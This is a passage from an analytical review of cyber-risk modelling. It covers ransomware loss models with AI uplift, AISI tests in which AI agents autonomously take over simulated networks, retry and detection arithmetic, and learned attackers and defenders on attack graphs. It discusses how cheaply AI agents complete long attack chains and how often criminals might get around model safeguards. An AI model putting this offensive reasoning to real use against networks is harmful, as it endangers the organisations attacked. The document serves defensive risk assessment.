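| Chance of success | Current | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Chance of success | Saturated | 1.3% | 4.4% | 18% |
| Annual loss | Current | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Annual loss | Saturated | $30 million | $196 million | $2.91 billion |

Comparing averages calculated in the same way, the researchers find that current AI increases the loss from this kind of ransomware. The most likely loss with current AI is almost the same as the $102 million without AI, but the two figures aren't comparable. The baseline is a simple product, while the figure with AI is the peak of a distribution produced by multiplying several uncertain numbers. Most results in such a distribution tend to cluster at the low end while a few are very large, so the peak can be far below the product of the most likely inputs.

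The top of the range for current AI is about 200 times the bottom, whereas moving from current to saturated AI only doubles the most likely loss. So wide a range is a problem for regulating AI by the harm it may cause. If a regulator set a limit of $500 million a year for this kind of ransomware, it couldn't use the model to tell whether current AI was above or below the limit. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Yuan and Murphy, 2026) also uses Bayesian networks, with phishing as its case study.

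Current AI raises the expected loss in seven of the nine models, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. The loss falls for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Part of the simulated experts' rationale for these decreases is that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

But some of the fall comes from how the simulated experts described uncertainty. For quantities, the model calculates the average as

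(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the baseline allows 1 to 40 groups, with 10 most likely, the average is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the same best guess but narrows the range to 8–12, the average drops to 10. The expected loss would fall by a quarter even though nobody had predicted fewer groups. I therefore put little weight on the two decreases.

### When an attack only partly succeeds

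In the model, an attack succeeds only if every step works, so a group that steals data but can't encrypt anything causes zero damage. In reality, the group could still threaten to publish what it stole. Murray and colleagues mention Cl0p, a ransomware group that increasingly steals data without encrypting it.

Suppose an attack needs only theft or encryption to succeed. The steps that both require (initial access, execution, privilege escalation, discovery, lateral movement, and command and control) all succeed with probability 0.104. If they do, theft succeeds with probability 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 and encryption with probability 0.80. If these are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.235 × 0.20 = 0.953. The attack then succeeds in 10.0% of attempts instead of 6.4%, and the annual loss without AI rises from $102 million to as much as $159 million. The increase would be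 smaller if attacks that achieve only one of the two did less damage.

The model may also overstate how reliable mitigations are, because it has only one attack path and the attacker must complete every step. Halving the chance of either initial access or lateral movement would therefore halve the expected loss. But a group that can't exploit a software flaw may buy a stolen password instead, a route the model doesn't include. The directory game showed how much of a mitigation's benefit can disappear when the attacker has another way in.

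The model also leaves out defenders' use of AI and the cost of mitigations. An analyst could still roughly compare the savings it predicts from a mitigation with what that mitigation costs. For example, if every target company adopted backups that lowered the probability of the impact step from 80% to 40%, the model would predict a saving of $51 million a year.

### What earlier success reveals about a victim

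For each step, the researchers asked the experts to assume that the previous step had succeeded. They argue that this is enough to calculate the whole attack's chance of success because every step is necessary. The argument is sound if success at one step implies success at all earlier steps, and if the experts picture the kind of company where an attacker could get that far.

It is easy to go wrong here. Suppose half of all companies have weak defences, where each of three steps succeeds 90% of the time, and the other half have strong defences, where each step succeeds 30% of the time.

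| How the analyst estimates each step | Calculation | Chance that all three succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all companies | 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60 | 22% |
| Given only the step before | 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.75 | 34% |
| Given all earlier steps | 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.84 | 38% |

The last row is correct. Each successful step makes it more likely that the company is one of the weak ones, which raises the chance of success at the next step. With nine steps, the error could be much larger.

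The network accounts for one cause of dependence between steps, because all the estimates for a given run assume the same AI ability. It has no node for the victim's defences, although these probably influence most of the steps. The researchers do allow for success at earlier steps in some estimates. For instance, they rate discovery as likely partly because the group already has administrator rights by then.

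### What happens when the tests run out

The researchers required tests that AI systems hadn't yet mastered, but AI systems were already improving on Cybench. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of its tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the 37 tasks its developer tried. If progress has continued at a similar rate, Cybench is now saturated or close to it. On BountyBench, the best score they cite is 12.5%, but its public ranking didn't yet include newer models. The "current" estimates are now a year old and were probably too low even when they were made.

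The model's estimate stops rising once an AI system can complete every task. Suppose one system finds the hardest flaw in a day for $1,000 and a later one finds it in a minute for $1. Both get the same score, so the network assigns them the same number of attempts per group, although the later system could make attacks far cheaper and faster. A saturated result is best read as an estimate for the least capable system that can complete every task in both tests.

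If the tests were replaced, the experts would have to make new estimates. A test in which an AI system attacks a whole simulated network would include steps such as lateral movement, so the experts would have less to guess. Its score still wouldn't show how many criminals would use the system or whether victims would pay.

The model also assumes that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI system. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for how often criminals can get around its safeguards. If they succeeded half the time, the illustrative loss with current AI would fall from $246 million to about $175 million. Safeguards could therefore prevent tens of millions of dollars in losses a year even if they didn't stop every group.

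### Comparing the model with real ransoms

The researchers check their baseline against actual ransom payments. In the model, ten groups of ten people collect about $21 million a year. At that rate, the roughly 3,000 people who work as affiliates would collect around $600 million. The research firm Chainalysis estimated worldwide ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million, so the baseline seems to be about the right size. This comparison doesn't test the recovery costs, though, which make up most of the damage.

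LockBit's record is harder to interpret because an affiliate could be a group or one person. LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, had about 190 affiliates and attacked over 2,500 victims in four years, or about three victims per affiliate each year. If an affiliate is a whole group, the model's 13 successes per group is about four times too high. If an affiliate is one person, a group of ten should have over 30 successes a year, and the model's figure is too low.

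Another weakness is that experts find it hard to account for rare, very expensive attacks when they estimate an average. *Who Pays?*, from the US policy institute CSIS, lists ransoms of $15 million paid by the casino operator Caesars in 2023 and $19 million paid by a law firm in 2026. These victims are much larger than the companies in the model, but their payments show how far a single ransom can exceed a typical one.

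None of these comparisons tests the model's estimates of how much AI helps attackers. Murray and colleagues don't compare those estimates with attacks in which criminals used AI, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. A controlled study could test the estimates by having similar teams attack the same test networks with and without AI, but Murray and colleagues point out that such studies are expensive and can't measure systems that don't exist yet.

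A simpler alternative would be to ask experts for the total loss directly. In a comment on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, someone who appears to be one of the modellers agrees that comparing the two approaches would be interesting, but argues that estimating the factors separately shows where the risk comes from and where experts disagree.

The ransomware example supports this argument. Whether AI would make victims more likely to pay was among the most disputed questions in the workshop, but the answer has little effect on the estimated loss. If AI does not change that decision, the illustrative loss falls only from $246 million to $240 million, whereas it falls to $205 million if AI attracts no new criminal groups. The experts' time would therefore be better spent on estimating how many groups AI would attract.

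## AI attackers measured on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, lets AI agents attack whole simulated networks and records how far they get. These tests include steps such as lateral movement, for which the ransomware model relies on experts' estimates. However, they measure agents working alone, not how much AI helps human attackers.

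### A 32-step attack with nobody defending

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one of these networks, The Last Ones, as having four subnets (separate sections of a network) and about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The designers planted weaknesses and arranged them in sequence, so they know at least one attack path exists. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't measure whether it could break in from outside.

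Each run has a budget of 100 million tokens, which covers everything the model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent learns whether it has completed the whole attack but gets no feedback on partial progress. A run that uses the full budget costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The simulated network in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the evaluation does not penalize the agent for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that a successful model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access.

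### From 16 steps to complete takeovers

AISI published these results in April and May 2026:

| Reported | Model | Complete runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

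On 1 December, AISI reported results on a harder network called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network of three separate Active Directory forests (groups of directories), with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on the machines. The agent had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

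Zero Energy has no planted attack path. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that SpecterOps, the maker of BloodHound, helped build it, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the goal. An attack graph based on what the reviewers knew would therefore have shown no complete path to the goal.

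Part of the explanation is a misconfigured router, which let the agents forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network and so reach protected services directly. A more careful check of the router might have revealed this route so that it could be included in an attack graph. But the agents also ran experiments and built their own tools to get through the hardened services, and a list of known techniques would probably have missed some of those steps.

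The test was also easier than a real attack because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, and the network had no security team. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

### What a completion rate implies for each step

Suppose that all 32 steps in The Last Ones are equally hard and independent, and that each succeeds with probability s. A run then succeeds with probability s³². For the two versions of Mythos Preview, this gives

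- 30% completion: s = 0.30^(1/32) = 0.963
- 60% completion: s = 0.60^(1/32) = 0.984

Raising the success rate per step by about two percentage points would therefore double the share of complete runs. An analyst who estimated that rate as 0.953 or 0.973 instead of 0.963 would predict 21% or 42% completion, respectively, instead of 30%.

Short paths are much less sensitive to changes in the failure probability. If a better attacker lowered the usual failure probability in the directory game from 0.05 per edge to 0.02, the chance of success would rise from 0.86 to 0.94 on a three-step path, but from 0.19 to 0.52 on a 32-step path. Fixed probabilities are therefore most likely to mislead defenders about long paths, which also look safest.

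The assumption that all steps are equally hard is unrealistic. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which suggests that some steps are much harder than others. If one of the 32 steps succeeded 30% of the time and the rest never failed, the attacker would still complete the whole chain 30% of the time. A careless change that made the hard step certain to succeed would then raise the completion rate to 100%. In a chain of equally hard steps, the same mistake would raise it only to 31%.

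The steps are also unlikely to be independent, because an agent that misunderstands the network early on may keep making related mistakes.

The agent can also retry a step within the same run. If each try has a 50% chance of working, five tries per step give each step a 96.9% chance of success and the whole attack a 36% chance. A sixth try raises these to 98.4% and 60%. The probability on an edge therefore depends on the attacker's budget as well as the model's skill. In April, AISI expected Mythos Preview to improve further with more than 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version levelled off within that budget, while three of the five models they examined were still improving when the budget ran out.

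### How little ten runs can establish

With so few runs, the true completion rates could be far from 30% and 60%. Standard exact 95% confidence intervals give:

| Complete runs | Completion rate | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 91.9–98.7% |
| 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 95.9–99.6% |

The intervals overlap too much for these runs alone to show that the newer version was better. If both versions were equally capable and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, the newer one would get at least six of them about 18% of the time. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%.

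A hundred runs with 30 successes would narrow the first interval to 21–40% and cost up to $8,500 at Opus 4.6's prices, but they would still measure performance on only one network. The risk could be much higher than the result suggests for a company whose network lacks the hardest step in The Last Ones, and lower for one with stronger access controls.

The evidence that models improved during 2026 is stronger than the evidence for a difference between any two rows. The average number of steps rose, Cooling Tower went from unsolved to solved, and the Astra models succeeded in all 23 completed runs on a network where GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

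### Why retries weaken effort as a barrier

If an attack succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Here (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails.

| Attempts | p = 1% | p = 30% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 3% | 66% | 94% |
| 10 | 10% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

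Many risk models, including Schneier's priced attack trees, assume that attackers avoid paths that take a lot of work. If expert time costs $100 an hour, 20 hours of expert work on The Last Ones would cost $2,000. An agent with a 30% chance of success per run would need 3.3 runs on average, which would cost about $280 at $85 per run. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs had a median cost of $168, and its fastest run cost about $50.

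In another experiment, AISI found that a model could chain five steps in a shared computing system to reach other users' data, for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the path but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

Weak models are also worth considering because they cost less. A full run of The Last Ones costs an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy 71 runs for the price of one with Opus 4.6. If each run had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 51% chance that at least one succeeded. But DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far on this network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model. If it can't do one of the later steps, every run will fail, however many the attacker buys.

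The same problem can affect stronger models. If a model always succeeds on 30% of companies' networks and always fails on the rest, its average success rate is 30%, but ten attempts against one company are no better than one. In software and mathematics tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget among separate attempts helped least when the agent worked in a persistent environment. Network attacks also take place in such an environment. The retry formula is therefore best treated as an upper limit unless testers have checked that repeated attempts on one network sometimes fail and sometimes succeed, as they did on The Last Ones.

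### How detection makes retries costly again

In AISI's tests, a failed attempt costs the attacker only tokens. In a defended network, it can also alert someone who closes the route. If defenders detect each failed attempt with probability d and then shut the attacker out for good, an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

| Chance of detecting a failed attempt | p = 30% | p = 60% |
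|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 81% | 94% |
| 50% | 46% | 75% |
| 100% | 30% | 60% |

To lower the chance that an attacker's first attempt works, the defender has to interrupt the attack while it is in progress. Even perfect detection after a failure doesn't do this. A long attack gives the defender many chances to interrupt it. If each of 32 steps had a 2% chance of triggering an effective response, 52% of attacks that would otherwise succeed would still get through. At 5% per step, 19% would. Nagaraja and Bahsi's healthcare score leaves out alerts, so it would not reflect this benefit.

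GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and its median was 15.4 hours. According to Diario TI, Haigh said that attacks like these would be detectable, but that detection would help only if defenders reacted in time. A team that checks overnight alerts the next morning could be too late for the fastest attacks.

There is less evidence on how well AI attackers do against active defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a simulated exercise involving two organisations, with monitoring software on every machine. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that an automated defender cut attackers' success to between 0% and 55%, but the company is promoting its own system. AISI's results are also inconclusive on this question, because Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody to act on its alerts.

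### How often scores need revision

AISI measures growth in AI capability with a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the longest tasks a model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* published this figure in December. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured at 80% reliability. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

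These estimates are rough. They cover self-contained tasks, only six of which take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Removing any single model from the data leaves the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but that doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on a combination of about fifteen cyber benchmarks.

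Such growth could make long paths through a graph much more likely to succeed. If a model completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time and n-hour tasks with probability 0.8ⁿ, a path that takes an expert 20 hours succeeds with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If the horizon doubles, so that the model completes two-hour tasks 80% of the time, that probability rises to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

| Months since scoring | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
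|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 3% | 6% |
| 6 | 7% | 16% |
| 12 | 21% | 47% |

At the faster rate, the 20-hour path becomes about 40 times as likely to succeed within a year, while a two-hour path's chance of success would rise only from 64% to 93%. Defenders should therefore recheck the long paths they once dismissed as too difficult before they recheck the ones they already consider dangerous.

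Under these assumptions, an annual review is much too slow, and even a quarterly one could leave the score of a long path about five times too low. A sensible schedule would rescore long paths every quarter and again whenever a major test shows a jump. Rescoring only when a newly named model appears would miss some changes, since AISI's results for Mythos Preview changed with a newer version of the same model. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC tells organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as likely out of date.

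The right score also depends on who can use the model. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. An attack path that only the best restricted models can complete may therefore need a higher score for ordinary criminals about half a year later, even if frontier models stop improving.

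Each score would be easier to update if the analyst recorded the model, the token budget and whether anyone was defending. Analysts can also check whether their preferred mitigation would remain the best choice against a stronger attacker. In the payment-file example, suppose the attacker always succeeds at every step that no mitigation has changed. Restricting only the agent would then achieve nothing, because the attacker could always get the file through the employee's account.

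## Attackers and defenders that learn or plan on the graph

AISI's tests measure general-purpose models on networks that AISI built. A defender can instead train an attacker on the organisation's own attack graph, then look for the defence that does best against it. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward when they work, and becomes more likely to choose the actions that brought higher rewards. An attacker trained this way is called a learned attacker because its behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules.

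### Training an attacker on a changing directory

Goel, Moore and colleagues (2024) did this for Active Directory in *Optimizing Cyber Defense in Dynamic Active Directories through Reinforcement Learning*. The graph is fixed in the edge-blocking game described earlier, but in this paper edges that depend on a log-in come and go, and each is present with a probability of 50%. A snapshot is the graph with one particular combination of log-ins.

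The attacker can also recover from failures. Each edge has a probability of detection, which ends the attack, and a probability of failure, which only closes that edge. After a failure, the attacker can try any other edge that starts from an account or machine it already controls. Suppose two such edges lead to the target, and each has a 10% chance of detection and a 10% chance of failure. An attacker that must stop after one failure succeeds 80% of the time, while one that can try the second edge succeeds 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 88% of the time.

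This flexibility makes the attacker's best plan hard to calculate, because the attacker has to remember which stretches of the graph it has crossed, failed to cross or not yet tried. In *Hardening Active Directory Graphs via Evolutionary Diversity Optimization-based Policies*, Goel, Ward and colleagues (2025) count 35 such stretches in a graph of 1,000 computers, which gives 3³⁵, or about 50 quadrillion, possible states. They prove that the problem is #P-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The defender's problem is just as hard, even when the defender can make only one block.

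The 2024 system therefore approximates the answer with two neural networks. The actor chooses which stretch to try next, and the critic estimates the chance of eventually reaching Domain Admin. The reward is 1 for reaching that account and 0 otherwise. The attacker practises in 20 copies of the game at once, each with a different defence and 50 snapshots. To speed up training, the program temporarily removes routes that the attacker never uses, if removing them doesn't change the critic's estimate.

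An evolutionary search builds the defences, starting with 20 plans that each block five edges. It creates new plans by moving a few blocks within a plan or combining two plans. The critic scores each new plan, which is much quicker than training another attacker against it. The search keeps plans that score close to the best one and usually drops the plan that adds the least variety. Variety matters because an attacker trained against only one kind of defence learns little about the others.

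The attacker and the defender take turns improving. Every 50 rounds of training, the defender replaces the plans that have become too easy for the attacker. The process takes four to five days.

### Small gains on synthetic graphs

Goel and colleagues compared their best defence with one from an earlier version of the method. To test each defence, they trained 50 new attackers, one for each of 50 random snapshots. These are the average success rates:

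| Computers in the graph | Earlier defence | New defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 57.5% | 54.4% |
| 2,000 | 45.1% | 43.2% |
| 4,000 | 30.9% | 29.5% |

The new defence did better on all three graphs, but only by 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points. The comparison doesn't include a simpler rule, such as greedy blocking, so it doesn't show whether several days of training are worthwhile.

This is best read as an early result, because the graphs are synthetic and contain only three types of edge. Log-ins also switch on and off independently, whereas real employees tend to log in at the same times of day. Goel and colleagues planned to test the method on real directories, but no such test seems to have followed. The 2025 article is a fuller account of work from 2022 and 2023 on directories that don't change. As a useful check, it reports that a related method came within 1% of the optimal solution on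 a graph of 500 computers. More recent projects have moved from blocking edges to planning a whole organisation's security work and guiding language-model agents.

### Why a weak attacker flatters the defence

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opposing strategy. If the trained attacker does worse than a best response would, a defence tuned against that attacker will look stronger than it is.

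Goel and colleagues provide a real example, because they tested one defence on each graph against several attackers:

| Computers in the graph | One attacker, trained without pruning | One attacker, trained with pruning | 50 specialists, one per snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 46.1% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 2,000 | 36.1% | 41.7% | 42.6% |
| 4,000 | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.9% |

A defender who used only the attacker trained without pruning would underestimate the specialists' success by 6 to 9 points, which is more than the improvement from the new defence. Better attackers also take longer to train. On the smallest graph, the specialists needed about 60 hours and the attacker without pruning needed about 15.

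Even the specialists probably fell short of the best response. On the smallest graph, with one of the three sets of edge probabilities, they succeeded 51.8% of the time, while the single attacker trained with pruning succeeded 54.7% of the time. Apart from sampling error, a true best response to each snapshot would do at least as well as a general strategy.

A weak attacker can also make the defender choose the wrong defence. In this invented example, the defender can afford either defence A or defence B, and the numbers are the attacker's chance of success:

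| Attacker's strategy | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Take the shortest route | 20% | 35% |
| Retry from another account | 30% | 40% |
| Wait for an administrator to log in | 70% | 45% |

Suppose the attacker has learned only the first two strategies in training. It succeeds at most 30% of the time against A and 40% against B, so the defender chooses A. A real attacker who knows how to wait then succeeds 70% of the time, whereas B would have limited every attacker to 45%.

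Intruders wait during identity snowball attacks, but the attacker in the 2024 model has no reason to learn to wait, because the snapshot appears to stay the same throughout an attempt. More training wouldn't help, because the limitation is in the design of the game.

Searching through many plans makes the problem worse. Suppose 20 plans would all allow a real attacker to succeed 50% of the time, and the critic's estimates for them range from 42% to 58%. The search will pick the plan that scored 42% because the critic underestimated it most. Training new attackers against the chosen plan, as Goel and colleagues did, catches some of these errors. But the new attackers learn by the same method from the same information, so they may miss the same attacks as the old ones. A team could reduce this risk by having people or a differently built attacker test the final plan too.

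### Planning a month's security work

*Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (Huff, Dale and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained defender that recommends a list of mitigations a security team could complete in one planning period, such as a month.

An organisation first rates the maturity of its own security practices under the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. A language model then links 42 of these practices to the mitigations in MITRE ATT&CK. Mitigations cost more for an organisation with less mature practices. For example, a small mitigation with a base cost of 8% of the budget costs 40% at the lowest maturity level and 16% at the highest.

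In each simulated period, the defender chooses its mitigations and then faces ten groups of attackers. These come from about 180 profiles the researchers compiled from some 1,900 public threat reports. A Markov model based on records of past attacks generates each group's sequence of techniques, predicting each technique from the ones just before it. The defender wins if all ten groups run out of resources before any of them causes serious harm.

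The learned defender won 37.5% of 1,000 simulated periods, and a planner that used conventional optimisation won 33.9% of the same periods. If the ten attacking groups were equally capable and independent, each would have succeeded against the learned defender in about 9% of periods. In a second set of 7,000 periods, the learned defender won 2.6% and the planner won 1.8%.

The simulated attackers also don't look for a best response. If the defender blocks stolen passwords, the Markov model still selects whatever techniques usually came next in past attacks. A real group would be more likely to look for something the defender had left open. The directory model's weakness is more serious here, because these attackers don't train against the defence at all.

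### From attack paths to a list of jobs

After training, the program reconstructs likely attack paths with a beam search, which extends many partial paths one step at a time and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. For each technique on the best paths, it selects the most effective mitigation from the defender's initial choices, and these mitigations become candidates for the final plan.

Huff and colleagues describe each candidate's value as a weighted combination of three things. In symbols, it could be written as

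vᵢ = a · pᵢ + b · sᵢ + c · log(1 + nᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the likelihood that mitigation i stops the technique, sᵢ is its share of the scores of the paths it appears on, and nᵢ is the number of times it appears. The logarithm keeps very frequent mitigations from dominating the list. The article doesn't give the weights a, b and c or the exact form of the logarithmic term.

The program then chooses the affordable set with the highest total value:

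maximise Σ vᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ B

where xᵢ is 1 if the plan includes mitigation i and 0 otherwise, cᵢ is its cost and B is the budget. Computer scientists call this a knapsack problem, because it resembles packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size.

For an invented example, take a budget of ten days of work and calculate each value as 0.5p + 0.3s + 0.1 · log₂(1 + n):

| Mitigation | Days | p | s | n | Value |
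|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security keys for log-in | 6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 7 | 0.99 |
| Phishing training | 4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 7 | 0.81 |
| Dividing the network into sections | 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.70 |

All three would take 14 days, so the team has time for only two. The keys and the training have the highest total value, 1.80, and take exactly ten days.

But the keys and the training are substitutes, since both stop attackers from using stolen passwords. Suppose attackers have two independent routes, a stolen password and a software flaw, and each works half the time without mitigations. The keys stop 90% of attacks that use a stolen password, and the training stops 60%. Dividing the network stops 70% of attacks that use the software flaw.

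| Plan | Days | Total value | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and training | 10 | 1.80 | 51% |
| Keys and divided network | 10 | 1.69 | 19% |
| Training and divided network | 8 | 1.51 | 32% |

The plan with the highest total value is the worst of the three. Once the keys are in place, the training lowers the chance of success on the password route only from 5% to 2%, and the other route remains unprotected.

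The reward in Huff and colleagues' training stage partly avoids this mistake, because part of it counts only the most effective mitigation for each technique. But the knapsack stage then adds the values as if they were independent. The conventional planner in the comparison also adds up separate benefits, so it may have been a weak baseline. A simple remedy would be to run the ten or twenty best plans from the knapsack calculation through the simulator before choosing one.

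Huff and colleagues also made plans for two US school districts. Both plans included dividing the network, blocking suspicious behaviour on computers, training users and restricting changes to system settings. The second district's plan also included a recommendation on account policies. Each recommendation was listed with the attack path it was meant to interrupt, which should help staff judge whether it makes sense. The case study didn't measure whether the plans prevented any attacks, so it shows only that the system can produce plausible plans.

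### Graphs drawn by language models

All these methods need a graph. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to build one from the log of an AI agent attacking a system. The model lists what the agent found, such as a website, a database or a flaw, and how one finding led to another. Ordinary software then removes loops and connects any disconnected parts to a single starting point.

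The researchers tested five models on logs from five exercises and compared the results with graphs drawn by human experts. The models found 70–90% of the key nodes in the experts' graphs. They took less than a minute per graph, compared with 30 to 90 minutes for an expert, and cost at most $0.64.

The models most often left out early exploration and final reports, which may not matter much to a defender, but some of their other errors matter more. In one exercise, GPT-4o noted that an interface was vulnerable but didn't identify the flaw that let users open one another's records. In two of the five exercises, the expert marked two nodes as vulnerable, but every model marked only one. The 70–90% figure covers only nodes, although a single missing edge can hide an entire attack path.

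A graph drawn from an agent's log contains only what the agent came across, so it leaves out parts of the network the agent never visited. Unlike BloodHound, it doesn't map rights that nobody has yet tried to use. But because it records what one attacker tried, it can reveal a step that no rule describes.

### A game on the drawn graph

The next stage treats the graph as a game called Cut-the-Rope. The attacker moves along a path towards a target, and the defender inspects one node at a time without knowing where the attacker is. Between inspections, the attacker advances a random number of steps, two on average. The program searches for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

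In one example, the defender should inspect a node for movement between machines 67% of the time and a database 33%. The attacker should split its attempts between two paths in the same proportions. This limits the attacker's calculated chance of success to 3.5%.

That figure isn't the probability of a break-in, because the edges carry scores for effort instead of probabilities. One part of the score is

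1 − (m − 1) / (J − 1)

where m is the number of messages in the log between a node and the next vulnerable one, and J is the number of messages in the whole log. If a log has 101 messages and 11 of them separate the two nodes, this part of the score is 0.90. The other parts do the same for tokens and money. An agent that happened to guess correctly on its first try would make a hard step look easy.

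The program turns the result into a short digest of advice, which it adds to the agent's standing instructions and updates after about every 80 tool calls. One version fills in a fixed template, and another has a language model write the advice. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested both on a simulated machine with Shellshock, a well-known flaw from 2014:

| Guidance | Successful runs | Success rate |
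|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 15 | 13% |
| Template | 3 of 15 | 20% |
| Written by a language model | 6 of 14 | 43% |

The abstract reports a rise from 20.0% to 42.9%, but the 20.0% is for the agents that received the template, not the unguided ones.

These numbers are too small to establish much. If the written advice made no difference, it would still come out at least this far ahead of no guidance about 9% of the time. The test also doesn't show that the game theory helped, because the template used the same kind of calculation and produced only one more success than no guidance. The agents may have benefited only from a good summary of their own progress. A further test could check this by having the language model write advice from the log without seeing the equilibrium.

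The researchers then had teams of agents attack each other's machines while defending their own. The opponents in these matches received no guidance, and the remaining matches were ties:

| Who received guidance | First challenge: won / lost | Second challenge: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking agent only | 33% / 43% | 19% / 24% |
| Defending agent only | 57% / 29% | 25% / 15% |
| Both, with separate graphs | 53% / 24% | 14% / 32% |
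| Both, with one shared graph | 38% / 33% | 52% / 29% |

Teams lost more often than they won when only their attacker received guidance. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suspect that these attackers kept following a recommended path after the other team had closed it. A planner's graph can go out of date within minutes when the opponent is also changing the system.

Guiding only the defender helped in both challenges. The shared graph did best in the second challenge, but its lead in the first was about one match. The researchers rated both challenges "very easy", and most of them work for Alias Robotics, which makes the system, so an independent test on harder networks would be valuable.

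### Assistants for security analysts

A learned defender can also advise a person instead of acting alone. Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Cloud Security*, trained an assistant for analysts who protect cloud systems. The assistant uses an attack graph to estimate where an intruder will go next, so the analyst can choose a countermeasure. For example, if a machine is allowed to send data anywhere on the internet, the analyst can restrict it to approved addresses.

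The assistant uses a theory that sorts players by how far ahead they think. A level-0 player acts randomly or follows a simple rule. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player anticipates levels 0 and 1, and so on. The assistant reasons at level 1, so it expects a level-0 attacker.

In Aref and colleagues' simulations, this assistant protected more data than one trained without the theory. People recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, also did better with its predictions. However, the researchers' mathematical guarantee assumes that the attacker's strategy stays the same.

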